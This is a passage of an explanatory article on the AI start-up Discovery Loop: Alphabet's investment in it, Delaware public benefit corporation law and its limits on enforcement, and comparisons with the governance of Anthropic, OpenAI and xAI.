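The money can hardly matter to Alphabet. If Alphabet owned 5% of Discovery Loop and the company grew to be worth $100 billion, the stake would be worth $5 billion, about 0.1% of Alphabet's own value. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press commentary, quotes CNBC's Arjun Kharpal saying that Google plans to spend $205 billion this year. At that rate, Google spends as much as the entire seed round in about two days.

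The cloud contract and the joint research are probably more valuable to Google, because they give it a demanding customer for its machines and keep it working with people who know its systems extremely well. Google has a similar relationship with David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. In June, the company chose Google as its preferred cloud provider, according to PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026).

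Google also had reason to fear a worse outcome, in which the four founders joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI and worked directly on a competitor to Gemini. According to Zeki, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to one of those three companies.

The investment could be a good decision even if the departures are a serious loss for Google. But the stake replaces very little of what Google lost. Dean and Vinyals no longer help run Gemini, and unless the research agreement is unusually generous, Google may learn about their new work only when they choose to share it.

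### What Delaware law requires

Dean has suggested that independence will let the founders put science ahead of profit. According to Axios, he told The New York Times that they might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist [sic] financial interests". Axios contrasts this with Google's position as a public company.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because public companies also do things that bring in no obvious profit. Google DeepMind, for example, gave away AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so other shareholders can't easily overrule them.

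Directors of an ordinary corporation run a legal risk if they openly put another goal ahead of the shareholders. In 2004 eBay bought 28% of craigslist, the classified-advertising company. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, cared more about serving its users than about profit, and in 2008 they took steps to keep eBay from gaining control. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court struck down some of those steps. The judge held that the directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise its economic value for stockholders.

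A public benefit corporation gives directors much better protection against a lawsuit like eBay's. Delaware created this form in August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. Dominguez calls Discovery Loop a Delaware corporation. The company hasn't publicly confirmed this, but Delaware is the usual choice for American start-ups that raise venture capital.

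Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit, or benefits, that the company names in its charter.

Suppose Discovery Loop's agents find a much better battery electrolyte. A carmaker offers $500 million for exclusive rights, while the company expects to earn $200 million by licensing the electrolyte to everyone. The directors of an ordinary corporation could choose to license it to everyone if they believed this would pay off for stockholders later, perhaps by attracting more customers. In a public benefit corporation, the directors could also do so simply because more people would get better batteries.

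They could also take the $500 million. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. The directors meet their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Both options in the example would probably meet this standard.

The law also limits directors' personal liability. Owning stock in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which helps founders who sit on the board. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. A Delaware charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. So with such a clause, a director who got the balance wrong would normally owe nothing, though a court could still order the company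 to change course.

### The benefit in Discovery Loop's charter

Discovery Loop hasn't published its charter or announced which public benefit the charter names. Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware corporation's charter from the state for a fee, but nobody seems to have posted this one online.

The closest public statement of Discovery Loop's public benefit is the mission on its website, which is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster. A charter could use similar words. Delaware defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders, and this includes scientific and technological effects.

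The charter's wording could matter a great deal. If the named benefit is faster scientific progress, a loop that speeds up AI research promotes it, even if the resulting AI is hard to control. The directors would then have to consider that danger only as part of the second interest, that of the people the company affects. If the charter named the safe development of AI, they would have to weigh safety as a separate goal. If it committed the company to making discoveries widely available, the exclusive battery deal would be harder to justify.

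A company has good reason to word its charter broadly, since its plans may change and amending the charter takes a shareholder vote. But if the wording is broad enough, almost any project will fit. Discovery Loop could sell its research tools only to advertisers and still argue that it was promoting technological progress.

At least every two years, the company must also give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. It must cover the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. If Discovery Loop became a corporation around the time of its launch, its first statement is due by about August 2028.

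The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), a law firm's note, lists the lack of these requirements among the features that make Delaware's rules less onerous.

This gives the board a lot of freedom, because it sets the goals, picks the measures and judges the results, like an AI agent that writes its own evaluator. Discovery Loop could report that it had run 100,000 improvement loops, which would be factual and objective, but stockholders would learn little from that about whether anyone outside the company was better off. They would learn more from the number of outside laboratories that had successfully used the company's discoveries.

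### Who can sue

Members of the public can't sue Discovery Loop for neglecting its public benefit. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a charter promised cheaper medicines, a patient who needed them would have no claim under it. People could still sue over other legal wrongs, such as a breach of contract or an injury from a defective product.

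Only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and in a private company those doing so must together own at least 2% of the shares. Stanciuc mentions press reports of a roughly $10 billion valuation, at which a 2% stake would be worth about $200 million. At a $50 billion valuation, it would be worth $1 billion.

Dean's 200 or so individual investors include several people who might care whether the company keeps its promises, such as Geoffrey Hinton. But if they each invested $100,000, as in the earlier example, together they would own only about 0.2% of a $10 billion company. To reach the 2% needed to sue, they would need to have invested about $1 million each, and all 200 would have to agree to sue.

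Radical and Khosla, as the lead investors, are much more likely to own 2%. So are the founders, but they are unlikely to sue themselves. Whether Alphabet qualifies depends on the size of its stake. If it does, it would have a right to sue that almost nobody else has, even if its shares carry no votes.

A lawsuit could also push the company away from the public benefit. The directors must balance three interests, including the stockholders' financial interests, so a large investor could sue them for giving profit too little weight. A court would probably defer to the directors whether they were sued for neglecting profit or the public benefit, but only stockholders can bring either suit.

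The rule would change if Discovery Loop listed its shares on a national stock exchange. Stockholders could then sue if they owned 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever was less. In a $10 billion company, $2 million is 0.02% of the shares, so the threshold would be a hundred times lower, and a group of concerned scientists could plausibly reach it.

Dean is therefore right that the company can make decisions that cost it money, and its legal form makes those decisions easier to defend. But the law leaves the choice to the directors. If a later chief executive wanted to make as much money as possible, the public could not force the company to follow Dean's original intentions.

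### How a company can drop the status

A public benefit corporation can also become an ordinary one by amending its charter. Only the board can propose the amendment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains. The owners of a majority of the outstanding shares then have to approve it. If the law or the charter gives a class of shares its own vote, a majority of that class must approve it too, under the Delaware Code's section on charter amendments.

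Until 2020, Delaware required a company to get the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to adopt or drop public benefit status. The state lowered this to a majority in an amendment that took effect when the governor signed it on July 16, 2020 (Micheletti, 2020, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*). The amendment also removed appraisal rights, which had let investors who opposed a conversion to public benefit status ask a court to set a fair price for their shares.

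The difference could become important for Discovery Loop as it raises more money. Suppose the four founders own 70% of the voting shares now, and later rounds reduce this to 55%. If they also controlled the board, they could drop the status or keep it, whatever the other stockholders wanted. Under the old rule, dropping it would have required about another 12% of the vote.

In practice the largest investors may have a veto, because venture capital firms often negotiate the right to block changes to a charter. Discovery Loop hasn't published those terms either. The charter can also require a larger majority than the law requires.

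### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, but each has given a body outside its ordinary investors some power over its board.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees who own no stock in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to gain the right to elect a majority over time. The trust can replace directors who neglect the company's mission without proving in court that they broke the law. Anthropic's investors can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of them agrees.

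OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation. The foundation owned about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring plan because they supervise charitable assets. In the settlement, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, and not profit, when deciding questions of safety and security. This rule is stricter than the three-way balance in Delaware's law.

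Neither arrangement guarantees good decisions. Trustees and foundation directors often depend on the company for information, and they may hesitate to oppose a successful chief executive. But they have the power to act, and their main job is to protect something other than the investors' money. Discovery Loop has announced no trust or foundation. Unless it has set one up privately, it answers to its directors and the stockholders who elect them, who for now are probably mainly the four founders.

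Elon Musk's xAI shows how little the legal form can mean without such a body. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the very general purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada's law required an outside assessment and a published report every year. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's law, which required a private statement every two years.

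MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC, reports that xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to Dailymotion's summary of the same CNBC investigation, the company had never published an impact report. A legal advocacy group found the change of status in Nevada's records. A year later, one of Musk's lawyers still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing, apparently unaware of the change.

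Nothing suggests that Discovery Loop's founders plan to do what Musk did, and their first benefit report isn't due yet. But Delaware law would let them make a firmer commitment now. They could publish the charter, release the benefit statement every year and have an outsider check it. They could also require a two-thirds vote to drop the status, or give an independent trust the right to choose a director. The seed round was oversubscribed, so the founders can probably insist on these terms now, but after another round or two they may need the new investors' permission.
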